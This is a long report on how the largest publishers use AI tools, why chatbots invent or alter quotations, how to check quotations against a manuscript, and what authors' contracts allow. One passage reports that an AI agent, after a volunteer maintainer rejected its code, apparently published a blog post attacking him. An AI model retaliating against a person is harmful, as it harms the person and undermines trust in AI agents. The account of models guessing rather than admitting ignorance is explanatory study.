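The company had taken a similar position in the spring, a week after Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl*. It was the only one of the Big Five to answer questions from Publishers Weekly, and it said that its contracts require "original" work and that it had trained editorial staff to "set parameters around A.I. use for authors and illustrators". In the answer Publishers Weekly reported, the company described how it talks to authors about their use of AI but not how it uses AI itself.

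According to Friedman's guide, Penguin Random House's standard contract asks authors to agree to some use of AI by the publisher for "business operations". Authors who read the contract closely therefore get some notice, though the phrase could cover anything from stock control to advertising copy.

Its reply to Publishers Weekly also suggests that it relies more on conversations with authors than on AI detectors such as Pangram. Friedman found that, as of early 2026, neither Penguin Random House nor any other Big Five publisher had announced a policy of screening manuscripts with detectors. Individual editors may still use them, and Friedman thinks this is more likely in non-fiction, where the result can help an editor start a conversation with an author. She also notes that the detection company CopyLeaks is marketing its product to publishers of all sizes, and that the *Shy Girl* case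 may have made some of them more interested. Hachette's annex lists spotting AI submissions as a possible use, but doesn't show that the company has started doing it.

### Why staff use the tools or resist them

The layoffs that left some employees reluctantly using AI to get through longer lists help explain both reactions. *Pri knjigah vedno več umetne inteligence*, another account of Wired's early October feature, published in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports that many editors and publicists see AI as an attempt to make up for understaffing after extensive layoffs.

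AI summaries could save editors time, since they may receive far more manuscripts than they can read. Friedman notes that in spring 2026 The Bookseller reported, from conversations at the London Book Fair, that some editors were using AI to summarise manuscripts. The main concern was about books the publisher had not yet bought, whose authors have no contract with it. The report did not establish whether the editors had permission or were using secure tools. Friedman adds that big publishers already have internal models that only their staff can use, so an editor could summarise a manuscript without it leaving the company.

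Workers told Wired that they often used AI because executives told them to, and International Business Times UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes as Authors Face Scrutiny* (2026) also describes employees under pressure to adopt it. Dan Sinykin, who wrote a history of how conglomerates changed American publishing, told Wired that Big Five executives have more in common with executives at other large companies than with their own editors and publicists. He thinks they want to maximise profit and are finding out how much they can do before staff revolt. Sinykin is an outside critic, but management introduced the contest, the licences and the "AI Champions".

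Employees who resist AI probably do so mainly because they fear for their jobs. A person who finds a good use for AI in a brainstorming session may be showing the company which job to cut. Parekh observes that workers in many industries feel they are training their replacements. Spending on AI while pay is low also causes resentment. Entry-level pay at the Big Five averaged less than $48,000 in New York in 2023, and the companies have since bought software that many of their staff did not ask for.

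There is also a professional reason. Editors depend on agents to send them good books, and those relationships can take years to build. An agent who suspects that an editor used a chatbot to save a few minutes on a rejection letter may send the next book to somebody else.

In an NPR interview published by Ideastream as *More than 70 writers send open letter about AI to literary publishers*, the novelist Jasmine Guillory said that editors and copyeditors were already swamped, and that assistants weren't getting the mentoring they needed because editors had too much work. She wanted publishers to hire more people. Giving routine copy to AI may relieve assistants today, but they have traditionally learned the trade by doing this kind of work.

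Neither Bot Mutiny nor Parekh mentions a union agreement on AI at the three houses. The resistance they describe consisted of complaints at town halls, objections in meetings and an open letter, none of which requires a company to act.

### What the industry survey adds

BISG's survey report *AI in Publishing 2026* (2026) gives some idea of whether these five companies are unusual. It describes the growth in organisations' use of AI as one of the clearest changes since the first survey a year earlier.

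| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 559 | 771 |
| Said their organisation used AI | 48% | 63% |
| Said they used AI as individuals | 46% | 38% |

The 63 percent is a share of respondents, not of companies. If forty employees of one large publisher took part, they would count forty times. The 2025 sample also included libraries, manufacturers, retailers, consultants and service providers, Publishers Weekly reported. BISG's summary has no separate figures for the Big Five.

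In a random sample of 771 people, chance would shift a figure like 63 percent by about three and a half points in either direction. The 15-point rise is much larger, so chance probably doesn't explain it, but a change in who volunteered to answer might.

Organisations' use of AI rose while individuals' use fell, possibly because companies were buying licences while some of their staff lost interest or became more hostile. Alternatively, people who used to rely on a personal chatbot may now use one at work and no longer count it as their own. The first explanation fits what employees told Wired about HarperCollins, where the licences came before any demand for them.

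In the 2025 results, the most common use of AI was administrative and operational work, reported by 24 percent of individuals, according to BookNet Canada. Marketing, audience engagement and data analysis were also among the most common uses, BISG reports. These uses are similar to those Wired's sources described. Ninety-eight percent of respondents reported significant concerns about AI, and copyright was the largest concern.

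### The open letter of June 2025, set beside the record

More than a year before the Wired features, authors asked the Big Five to make seven pledges, which Literary Hub's *Against AI* reproduces in full. None of the five appears to have adopted them, but a publisher could have kept some of them without signing anything.

| Pledge, in short | Met, broken or unknown? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish no books written with AI | Partly met | Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl* in the United States, but its British arm had already published it |
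| Invent no authors for AI books, and allow no pseudonyms for them | Unknown | The accounts report no case at the five houses |
| Use no AI to design any part of a book | Probably broken | Employees told Wired that AI had helped to design cover art |
| Replace no employee with AI, wholly or partially | Probably broken in part | AI writes some of the copy that staff used to write |
| Create no jobs to oversee AI writing or art | Unknown | The accounts mention no such job at the American houses |
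| Turn no existing job into monitoring AI | Unknown | HarperCollins gave staff extra duties, but to find uses for AI |
| Hire only human audiobook narrators | Unknown | Friedman reports AI narration mainly at scholarly and professional publishers |

The entry on cover art is based on accounts from anonymous employees, and Bot Mutiny doesn't say which of the three houses it happened at. Whether the entry on replacing staff is accurate depends on how strictly one reads "partially". Publishers have both laid people off and adopted AI, but the accounts don't show that any company dismissed a particular person because a tool could do the job.

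Most of the pledges apply only to AI "built on the stolen work" of writers and artists, or to tools that stole from them. A publisher could argue that its software doesn't fit this description. Authors would probably reject that argument for Claude, which HarperCollins has licensed. In 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping a library of pirated books, but ruled that training on books was fair use.

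NPR contacted all five publishers about the letter before its first report and heard only from Simon and Schuster. A spokesperson, Susannah Lawrence, said the company took the concerns seriously and was "actively engaged in protecting the intellectual property rights of our authors". Her statement addressed the authors' grievance against AI companies but not their requests about the publishers' own conduct on covers, employees and narrators.

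Some publishers have gone further. Friedman's guide cites Microcosm, a smaller house that has essentially declared itself opposed to AI. A company with thousands of employees and AI features already built into its office software would find such a promise much harder to keep, and the letter's wording makes few allowances for this. Guillory, who signed the letter, was more flexible on NPR and accepted that AI could make parts of book production more efficient, as long as people made the art.

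The letter also warned that the authors' future contracts would reflect their beliefs as far as possible. Guillory said she had talked to many authors who had already added AI clauses. She thought that authors with bargaining power would have to go first, because a debut novelist may not think to ask for one or may be unable to insist on it.

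## Why does an AI tool invent a quotation, and how can the error be caught?

According to The A.V. Club, one author told Wired that marketing copy for a novel contained quotations that were not in the book. An ordinary request to a chatbot can produce this error. If a copywriter asks for "three striking lines from this novel", the request already sets the form of the answer, which is three sentences in quotation marks that each sound like a good line from a book of this kind.

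The model then generates the answer piece by piece. Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact, but the model produces quotation marks like any other text, without starting a search of the manuscript. If the manuscript is in the prompt, the model can copy from it, because words that appear there become much more probable in the answer. If the manuscript is missing, the model will most likely write something that sounds like a striking line from such a novel. The copywriter gets three polished sentences in both cases, so their polish doesn't show whether they are real quotations.

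### When the model never saw the novel

A copywriter might type in only the title and the author's name, or attach a file that the tool fails to open. An unpublished novel is unlikely to be in the model's training data, so the model could quote it accurately only by luck. But it can still imitate the genre, and a title that suggests a thriller on a remote island is enough to get a sentence about fog and secrets.

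The closest measurement comes from medicine and concerns references, which are like quotations in that a plausible one is worthless unless it is real. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to supply references to research papers without searching the web. Depending on the model, between 10.2 and 98.4 percent of responses contained a reference to a paper that the researchers could not find in any index. Among the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3 percent, and only 31.8 percent of responses were right in every detail.

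A model may have memorised parts of famous old books. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, had a probability of less than 0.1 percent of producing one passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* exactly. The probability rose to about 41 percent when the researchers allowed up to five single-character changes, and the differences were in the punctuation. A model can therefore get a well-known line almost right from memory. Memory is much less help with a new novel, which has not had time to be quoted widely online.

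### When the model saw only a summary or a part

Copywriters often have a synopsis, an editor's notes or the opening chapters to hand, and may paste in only those. The model then has the characters' names, the setting and the plot, which makes an invented line more convincing. If the synopsis mentions that Ines discovers who burned down the boathouse, the model can easily give her an angry speech about it that the author never wrote.

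The copywriter may not realise that the model received only part of the book. Some tools split a long document into passages and give the model only those that seem relevant to the question. This works well for a question like "Where does Ines find the key?" but poorly for a request for "striking lines", which could be anywhere in the book.

An AI tool can also turn a description into a quotation. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives an example involving Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, carried out the study with the BBC. ChatGPT quoted Trudeau as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war", but he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the journalist who reviewed the answer thought the error probably came from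 those reports. In the same way, an AI tool writing an advertisement could attribute an editor's phrase about a novel to the novelist.

### When the model had the whole novel

The model may paraphrase inside the quotation marks even when the full text is in the prompt. It has learned to summarise and reword documents as well as to copy them, and a request for striking lines doesn't clearly rule out rewording. At each step, it may replace the author's next word with a more common one that also fits, and the rest of the sentence may then change to suit it. The risk is probably greatest where the author's phrasing is unusual, which is often why the line was worth quoting.

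The EBU study gives another example of this smoothing. The BBC had quoted the trade union leader Sharon Graham, who said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts" of as much as £8,000. The AI search tool Perplexity cited the BBC's article and kept the figure, but it misquoted her plain, angry language as "Our members cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000".

*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports the same problem with interviews between parents and teachers, from which the AI system had to extract parents' concerns and attach a quotation to each. Only 46.9 percent of the quotations from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 appeared word for word in the transcript, or 59.4 percent if differences in punctuation are ignored. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, reached 95 percent on the same material. The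 test used only ten transcripts, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The instructions asked for concerns in the parents' own words but didn't say that the quotations had to be exact.

### Why training can reward a guess

A colleague who hadn't read the novel would probably admit it, but a language model often gives an answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, traces the problem to two stages of training.

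In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with the easier job of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They imagine a pile that is half valid statements and half random errors, and sort it using the probabilities that the model gives to each statement. They then prove a lower limit on how often the model will produce errors of its own:

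error rate ≥ 2 × sorting mistakes − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

"Sorting mistakes" is the share of the pile put on the wrong side. The fraction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is usually small after pretraining.

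Sorting is easy when there is a pattern to learn, which is why models rarely misspell words, but it is hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model that has just finished pretraining will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The exact wording of a novel is similarly arbitrary, because nobody can work out a sentence from the plot, and the author wrote only a tiny fraction of the plausible sentences. If a model could separate real lines from invented ones no better than chance, it would sort half of them wrongly, and the formula would put its error rate close to 100 percent. Having the manuscript in the prompt makes the task much easier but doesn't remove every error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three every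 time, although the question contained the word, which has one D.

In the second stage, developers refine the model and test it. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". If the tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose an average of 0.8 points, and "I don't know" would be the better answer. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the others that reward guessing.

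This theory explains why guessing persists, but it doesn't predict how often a given chatbot will invent a line of dialogue. It fits how chatbots behaved in 2025, when the assistants in the EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in an earlier BBC test. A request for exactly three quotations adds to the pressure to guess, since an answer with two looks incomplete. A copywriter can reduce that pressure by telling the model to return fewer quotations, or none, if it can't find three in the text.

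### How often models misquote

The best recent comparison is *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in September, which tested 14 models. The researchers gave each model sections of four American medical guidelines and asked it 222 questions. The model had to support each claim with a short, word-for-word quotation and name the section it came from. A program then checked whether the quotation appeared in that section, allowing small differences in formatting, such as capitalization, and an ellipsis in the middle.

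| Model | Quotations | Identical, character for character | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 717 | 93.0% | 99.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 845 | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 713 | 61.7% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 55.8% | 66.2% |

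The best models made no errors, while about a third of the quotations from the two weakest failed. Those two are small models, which are cheaper to run, and an employee using a marketing tool may not know which model it uses. Developers have released stronger models since this test.

A model with a perfect score on 682 quotations could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.4 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the conditions were favourable, because the material contained the answers. A novel is much longer than a few sections of a guideline, and its language is less predictable. However, some of the failures may have been real sentences that a model credited to the wrong section, which would be less serious than making them up.

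In this test, 97.4 percent of GPT-5.4's quotations passed, compared with 46.9 percent in the test with parents' interviews. The tests differed in language, task and checking rules, so the instructions can't explain the whole gap. But only the medical prompt required exact copying, and a copywriter would be foolish to leave that requirement out.

The EBU study gives a higher error rate than the best results above, but it is older and measured something different. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 percent had significant problems with those quotations. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which used the fewest quotations. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, so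 these figures don't describe today's products. The assistants also had to find their own sources, whereas Zhang and colleagues supplied the sources.

An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found that 13 percent of the quotations AI assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article, Nieman Lab reported. That figure isn't directly comparable to the later study's 12 percent, because the BBC counted individual quotations and the later study counted whole answers, each of which might contain several.

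### Why a small error rate still matters

The risk of a false quotation grows with the number of quotations used to market a book. If a model gets 98 percent of its quotations right and its errors are independent, the chance that all ten quotations in a campaign are correct is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. That leaves about an 18 percent chance that at least one is false. The figures below are illustrative and use the same calculation.

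| Chance that one quotation is false | At least one error in 3 | At least one error in 10 | At least one error in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

The errors would probably come in clusters. If the tool failed to open the manuscript, all ten quotations may be false, and if it worked properly, all ten may be fine. At the same average error rate, clustering means fewer campaigns contain an error, but those that do contain more.

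Authors and publishers also see the same error rate differently. If a company publishes 1,000 books and uses three AI-selected quotations for each, an error rate of 0.5 percent means it would print about 15 false quotations. The affected authors could reasonably be furious, even though the company could fairly call its tool 99.5 percent accurate.

### Two cases from 2026

The best-documented recent case in a book is Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*. Kirkus Reviews' *New Book on AI Contains Fake AI-Generated Quotes* reports that Matt Holt, an imprint of BenBella Books, published it in May 2026. Simon and Schuster only distributed it. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* says reporters found more than half a dozen false or wrongly credited quotations in the sections they reviewed.

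The errors took several forms. The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words Rosenbaum's book attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations supposedly from her book "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong". A quotation from the researcher Meredith Broussard was genuine, but it came from a radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. One from the philosopher Lee McIntyre began with his real words and continued with a phrase he didn't recognise.

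BenBella did not respond to The New York Times, and Simon and Schuster declined to comment. Rosenbaum took responsibility and said he was working with the editors to correct the text. In a Fortune essay in October, he wrote that the new edition quotes Swisher correctly and that he had confirmed the wording with her. He says the errors arose because AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. That could explain McIntyre's half-real quotation, but it fits Swisher's less well, since she didn't recognise it as a garbled version of anything she had said.

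Rosenbaum says early AI mistakes were easy to spot because they came with dead links or sources that didn't exist, but the ones that got past the editors read well. McIntyre told The New York Times that the ideas in the quotations it had flagged were consistent with his work, so even an expert reading for sense might have missed the errors.

In the other case, the technology site Ars Technica published an article on 13 February 2026 about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used piece of software. Shambaugh had rejected code submitted by an AI agent, and the agent had apparently responded with a blog post attacking him. The article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written.

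There are two explanations of where the fabricated quotations came from. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, guessed that a chatbot had made them up because his blog blocks AI agents and it could not read the page. Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, then gave a different account, which Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards was ill and had tried to use an AI tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material". When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. Edwards's account is stronger because he was describing his own actions, while Shambaugh was guessing. But readers could not have told from the published quotations which explanation was right, because a paraphrase and an invention can look alike.

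404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Ars Technica took the article down the same day. The site also apologised to Shambaugh. Its *Editor’s Note* (2026) called the episode "a serious failure of our standards" and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. Ars Technica had dismissed Edwards by the end of the month. Publishers cannot withdraw printed books within hours, as a website can with an article, so checking before publication is more important for books.

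### How to check a quotation against the manuscript

A publisher can check quotations more easily than a newspaper can because it has a complete electronic copy of the source. It doesn't need AI to check whether a line is in the novel. An employee can check a few quotations with a word processor's search function. For hundreds, a simple program can do the same job in four steps.

1. **Collect the quotations.** The program takes every passage in quotation marks from the marketing copy. Someone should add any lines that a designer has set in large type or italics without quotation marks.
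2. **Normalise both texts.** The program makes trivial differences disappear by converting curly quotation marks to straight ones, joining words that a line break has split, and reducing double spaces to one.
3. **Search for an exact match.** If the whole quotation appears in the manuscript, the wording is right. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the program searches for the part on each side and checks that they come in the right order.
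4. **Measure the near misses.** For anything it has not found, the program compares the line with every stretch of the manuscript of about the same length and shows the closest one.

The usual measure of closeness is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "boat" to either "boats" or "goat" takes one edit.

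Here is how the check would work on four lines from an invented novel:

| Line in the marketing copy | Closest line in the manuscript | Edit distance after normalising | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wasn't the sea that frightened her. | It wasn’t the sea that frightened her. | 0 | Keep it |
| She was not afraid of the dark water. | She was now afraid of the dark water. | 1 | Restore the author's wording |
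| Every house on the island kept one locked room. | Every house on the island had a locked room. | 7 | Restore the author's wording |
| Grief is a harbour with no boats. | Nothing within 10 edits | Over 10 | Delete it |

The first line fails a strict search only because the manuscript has a curly apostrophe. The second differs from the original by one letter but means the opposite. A program that approved anything within three edits would accept the second line and reject the third, even though the third is closer to what the author meant. Edit distance is useful for finding the right passage, but a person should decide what to do with it.

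The employee should copy the correct wording from the manuscript, because asking the chatbot to fix the quotation could introduce another error. The program should also run again when the proofs are final, in case the author has cut a quoted line.

A better-designed tool could avoid most of this work by not letting the model retype the line. It could number every sentence in the manuscript, ask the model only for the numbers of the best ones, and have ordinary software copy those sentences into the advertisement. The model could still pick a dull line, but every quotation would come from the manuscript. Zhang and colleagues mention a system, LongCite, that works similarly by pointing to the numbered sentences that support an answer.

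### What a search misses

A search confirms that the words are in the book, but not who said them. If the copy attributes the villain's line to the heroine, the quotation will still pass the search. ChatGPT made this kind of mistake in the EBU study, crediting Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by another Ukrainian politician, Yulia Svyrydenko, even though the source named the right person.

People make this mistake too. In August 2026 New York University Press withdrew C.W. Howell's *Designer Science*, a history of the intelligent design movement, and said it was destroying its stock. Howell had mistaken a passage in a court ruling for a direct quotation from the biochemist Michael Behe, according to Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* (2026). Searching the ruling for the passage would not have caught the error, because the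 words do appear there.

Cutting a sentence can also change its meaning. If a character thinks, "Some nights I dream that I killed him," an advertisement could quote "I killed him," and the quotation would pass an exact search. An employee has to read the surrounding text to catch this. The medical test found a milder version of the problem. Claude Opus 5 copied every quotation correctly, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of its claims. Most of the other claims were partly supported but included some detail that the quoted words didn't cover.

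Novels also contain other people's words, such as a song lyric or a line of poetry at the start of a chapter. The memorised passages from *Orlando* were quotations from other texts. A search of the novel would find such quotations, so an advertisement could still wrongly credit them to the novelist.

Searching the manuscript only helps with text that is supposed to appear in it. A chatbot writing a press release can invent praise from a reviewer as easily as a line of dialogue, and the publisher would have to check that praise against the original review. The chatbot can also describe a scene that doesn't happen in the novel, without using quotation marks, so someone who has read the novel has to read the copy to catch the error.

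## What does a publishing contract let the publisher do with AI?

A publisher can print an invented quotation without breaking its contract with the author. Older contracts rarely mention which tools either side may use, so a publisher with the right to write the advertisements can generally give the job to a freelancer or an LLM. The author has a complaint under the contract only if a clause on AI forbids this or the result breaks another clause.

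### Notice, consultation and approval

Those older clauses give authors rights of very different strength. *Understanding and Negotiating Book Publication Contracts* (2018), a guide from the American non-profit Authors Alliance, explains the differences. A notice clause only requires the publisher to tell the author about a use of the book. A right to be consulted requires the publisher to listen to the author's views, but the publisher still decides. Under a right to approve, the publisher cannot go ahead without the author's agreement.

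Even a right of approval is limited, because publishers often insist that the author may not "unreasonably" withhold it. This means the author needs a good reason to refuse. If the copy quotes a line that isn't in the novel, that is obviously a good reason. It is less clear whether an author could reject a decent back-cover description only because an LLM wrote it.

The guide illustrates how much contract wording matters with the example of Janice Rhoshalle Littlejohn, whose contract offered her a choice of three covers. She crossed that out and wrote in a right to the final say. When the three designs came, she disliked them all and proposed a designer she knew. The publisher resisted until she pointed to the clause. If she had only had a right to be consulted, the publisher could have heard her objections and still printed one of the three.

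The Authors Guild's *Negotiating a Book Contract* (2022) advises writers to obtain the right to approve substantive changes to the text and to review the copyedit, but not every contract grants these rights. Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about bad deals, quotes several real clauses in *Editing Clauses in Publishing Contracts*. One requires the publisher to consult the author about substantial changes, but in any dispute "Publisher's decision shall prevail". Another, which is very common, allows any edit that does not "materially" alter the meaning.

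That second clause could permit extensive AI editing. Writer Beware has received complaints about an editor who tried to remove the word "was" and every word ending in "ly" from a manuscript. An LLM told to tighten the prose could make similar changes to a whole novel in minutes, and the publisher could argue that they hadn't changed the meaning.

According to the Authors Guild, most contracts let the publisher choose the finished book's "style, manner, and price". The sample consultation clause from Authors Alliance covers "jacket, cover design, and copy", so an author with that wording should get to comment on the back-cover description before it is printed.

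Control over advertisements is harder for authors to get. Even under the Authors Guild's *Model Trade Book Contract*, which the Guild drafted to favour authors, the publisher decides "all details" of advertising and promotion, and the author has no veto.

### The statement of April 2026 and its revision

On 16 April, the Authors Guild (2026) issued a statement covering authors' manuscripts and personal information. The Guild asked publishers to get written permission for uploads, opt out of training, and sandbox their internal systems, closing them off so that manuscripts don't become training material. It also said publishers should not edit with AI, except for basic spelling and grammar checks.

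The statement came with a model clause for authors to propose, which is binding only if both the author and the publisher adopt it. The Guild changed the wording six days later.

| | 16 April | 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading the book to a consumer-facing AI system | Only with the author's written permission | Only with written permission, or as the contract otherwise allows |
| Training, if the author permits an upload | Publisher must use "guardrails" to prevent it | Publisher must prevent training by "third-party AI companies", for example by opting out in the settings |
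| Editing with AI | Banned, except for basic spelling and grammar checks | "Substantially" editing is banned, with the same exception |
| Changes to text or art that the publisher proposes | Publisher guarantees that AI did not create them | No guarantee |

The new wording on training is more practical because it specifies what an employee should do. The changes to the last two rows favour publishers. Under the first version, a publisher that used AI to rewrite one paragraph was in breach. Under the second, the author has to show that AI edited the manuscript "substantially", and the clause doesn't define "substantially".

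The guarantee, or warranty, mattered because editors usually suggest changes and leave the author to accept or reject them. A publisher could therefore pass on ideas from AI and still say that it never edited the manuscript with AI. The warranty covered any change the publisher "proposes", so it would have applied to those suggestions too. It also covered art, which the revised clause on editing leaves out.

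The revised statement gives no reason for the change, but one possible reason is that large publishers would probably refuse to sign a warranty. A publisher that gives a warranty is generally liable if it is false, even if nobody there knew, and a large company can't be sure what a freelance copyeditor or designer used at home. An author may be better off with a weaker clause that publishers accept, though publishers then lose a strong reason to ask their freelancers about AI.

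In its revised statement, the Authors Guild still says that publishers should not use AI to edit beyond spelling and grammar, but a clause directly below allows some such editing.

### The exception for internal tools

The Authors Guild now keeps all its AI contract wording in *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*. The main clause reserves AI rights to the author, so the publisher has no right to use the book to train generative AI, or in anything an AI system produces, unless the contract expressly grants it.

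As an exception, the same clause lets the publisher use the book in internal AI tools without the author's consent "in the normal course of Publisher's internal operations", including to improve marketing and advertising and to make the book easier to find in searches. The Authors Guild says that many publishers already work this way and that authors "will likely have to allow this". It advises authors to keep the exception narrow.

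The clause is worded fairly broadly, although the Authors Guild calls it a "narrow carveout" in its press release. It lists marketing and searchability only as examples, after the words "including but not limited to". A publisher could reasonably say that summarising the novel for its sales staff is also a normal internal operation.

The clause doesn't define "internal" either. HarperCollins, for example, has licensed Claude, another company's model. People in publishing would probably call that an internal system if the licence bars training, but the exception doesn't require the licence to do so. Because the exception qualifies a ban on training, a publisher might even argue that it may train its own marketing tool on the book. The Guild plainly doesn't want that, since it recommends sandboxing, but the recommendation is in its commentary, which isn't part of the contract.

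The exception also gives publishers more freedom than the Guild did in its April statement, where it asked for written permission before anyone uploads a book to "any AI". An author who wants to stay closer to the statement could list the permitted uses, rule out training and require the publisher to disclose AI-written copy, which the exception does not require.

Authors can choose which clauses to use, and can add them to an existing contract by amendment. The clauses also cover licensing for AI training and the author's own use of AI. Publishers Weekly reported on an earlier set of clauses that required the author's written consent for AI translation, audiobook narration and cover art. The current artwork clause lets a designer use AI as a tool as long as a person controls the final image and most of it is human work, so ordinary Photoshop retouching would be allowed.

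### Three cases

Suppose an advertisement for a novel quotes the line "Grief is a harbour with no boats", which isn't in the book. In the first case, a copywriter produced the advertisement on the publisher's internal system. In the second, the copywriter pasted the manuscript into a public chatbot. In the third, which doesn't involve the advertisement, an editor used an LLM for a line edit, reworking sentences for style and clarity.

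| Case | Contract with no AI clause | Guild's wording of 16 April | Guild's current clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation, internal system | Probably no breach | No breach | No breach of the AI clauses |
| Same copy, public chatbot | Unclear | Breach, unless the author gave written permission | Breach, unless the author gave written permission |
| Line edit by AI | Breach only if the publisher ignored a right to approve edits | Breach | Depends on "substantially" |

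In the first case, the exception allows the copywriter to use the novel with an internal marketing tool. The ban on uploads doesn't apply because the tool is not consumer-facing. The ban on editing doesn't apply either, because it covers manuscripts, not advertisements. None of the Guild's AI clauses requires the advertising copy to be accurate.

The author might do better with an older clause, such as one giving the author approval of the back cover copy. If the false line appeared there, the publisher would be in breach for not seeking that approval, whether a person or an AI wrote the line. The author could also cite the promotion clause in the Authors Guild's model contract, which lets the publisher advertise with the author's name and "selections from the Work", and argue that an invented line is not a selection from the work. The publisher would answer that this clause permits it to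 use real extracts but doesn't promise that every advertisement will be correct. No court appears to have ruled on this.

In the second case, the publisher breaks the contract when the copywriter pastes the manuscript into a public chatbot without written permission, even if every quotation in the advertisement is accurate. The Guild's clauses protect the author's control of the manuscript, so a false advertisement from an internal system does not break them.

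The clause forbids uploading "the Work", but it's debatable whether that includes one chapter or a synopsis the editor wrote. The author would also struggle to prove what happened, because the finished copy doesn't show which account was used to produce it. And if the copywriter had turned training off and the text never leaked, the author might win but recover almost nothing, because contract damages normally depend on a loss.

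An author whose contract has no AI clause is in a much worse position. Friedman sees no clear legal standard for suing over undisclosed AI use unless a contract prohibits it. The Authors Guild says an unauthorised upload "may" violate copyright or privacy. That caution is appropriate because the publisher already has a licence to reproduce the book, and a court would have to decide whether the licence covers uploading it to a chatbot.

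The timing of copyright registration could be a further problem. Authors Alliance explains that an American author who has registered in time can claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 without proving a loss. For an unpublished manuscript, US law requires registration before the infringement begins. Publishers commonly register a book around publication, so an author whose manuscript was uploaded during editing usually couldn't claim these damages.

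The third case is the hardest. The publisher has probably edited "substantially" if the LLM reworked sentences throughout the novel, but probably not if it changed a few phrases in one chapter. The heading of the Guild's clause refers to "substantive" editing, which in publishing usually means work on content and structure. That doesn't settle the question, because "substantially" is about how much the editor changed. A new last line, for example, could transform a novel without being a large edit. To argue that reworking sentences is substantial editing, an author could cite Writer Beware, which groups line editing with work on plot and structure as serious editing that needs the author's cooperation.

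The publisher could also point out that it only suggested edits. If the author accepted them all, the publisher has respected the author's right to approve edits, even though the author didn't know where they came from. The warranty that the Guild dropped would have settled this in the author's favour.

These clauses bind only the publisher. Friedman is most concerned about service providers, such as a publicist hired directly by the author who uses AI to generate much of the campaign. An author would need a separate term in the contract with that provider.

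### What the Big Five's contracts are known to contain

Publishers don't usually make their contracts public, so there is no complete answer. The most useful account, now two and a half years old, is Hershberger (2024), *Some Publishers Begin to Add AI Language to Contracts*, in Publishers Lunch. It reported that Penguin Random House, Hachette and Macmillan had contract wording available that barred them from using an author's work to train AI, or licensing it for training, without express permission. In many cases the wording wasn't in the standard contract, and the publisher added it only if the author or agent asked.

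That promise would not help in any of the three cases unless the copywriter had left a chatbot's training setting on, because it doesn't cover marketing copy or editing. The "business operations" wording in Penguin Random House's standard contract probably lets the company use AI at least as freely as the Guild's exception does. There is no comparable public account of the terms at HarperCollins or Simon and Schuster.

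A company's published policy protects an author less than a contract term does. Writer Beware warns that many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, which cancels any promise made outside the document. Hachette's online FAQ, for instance, might not bind the company.

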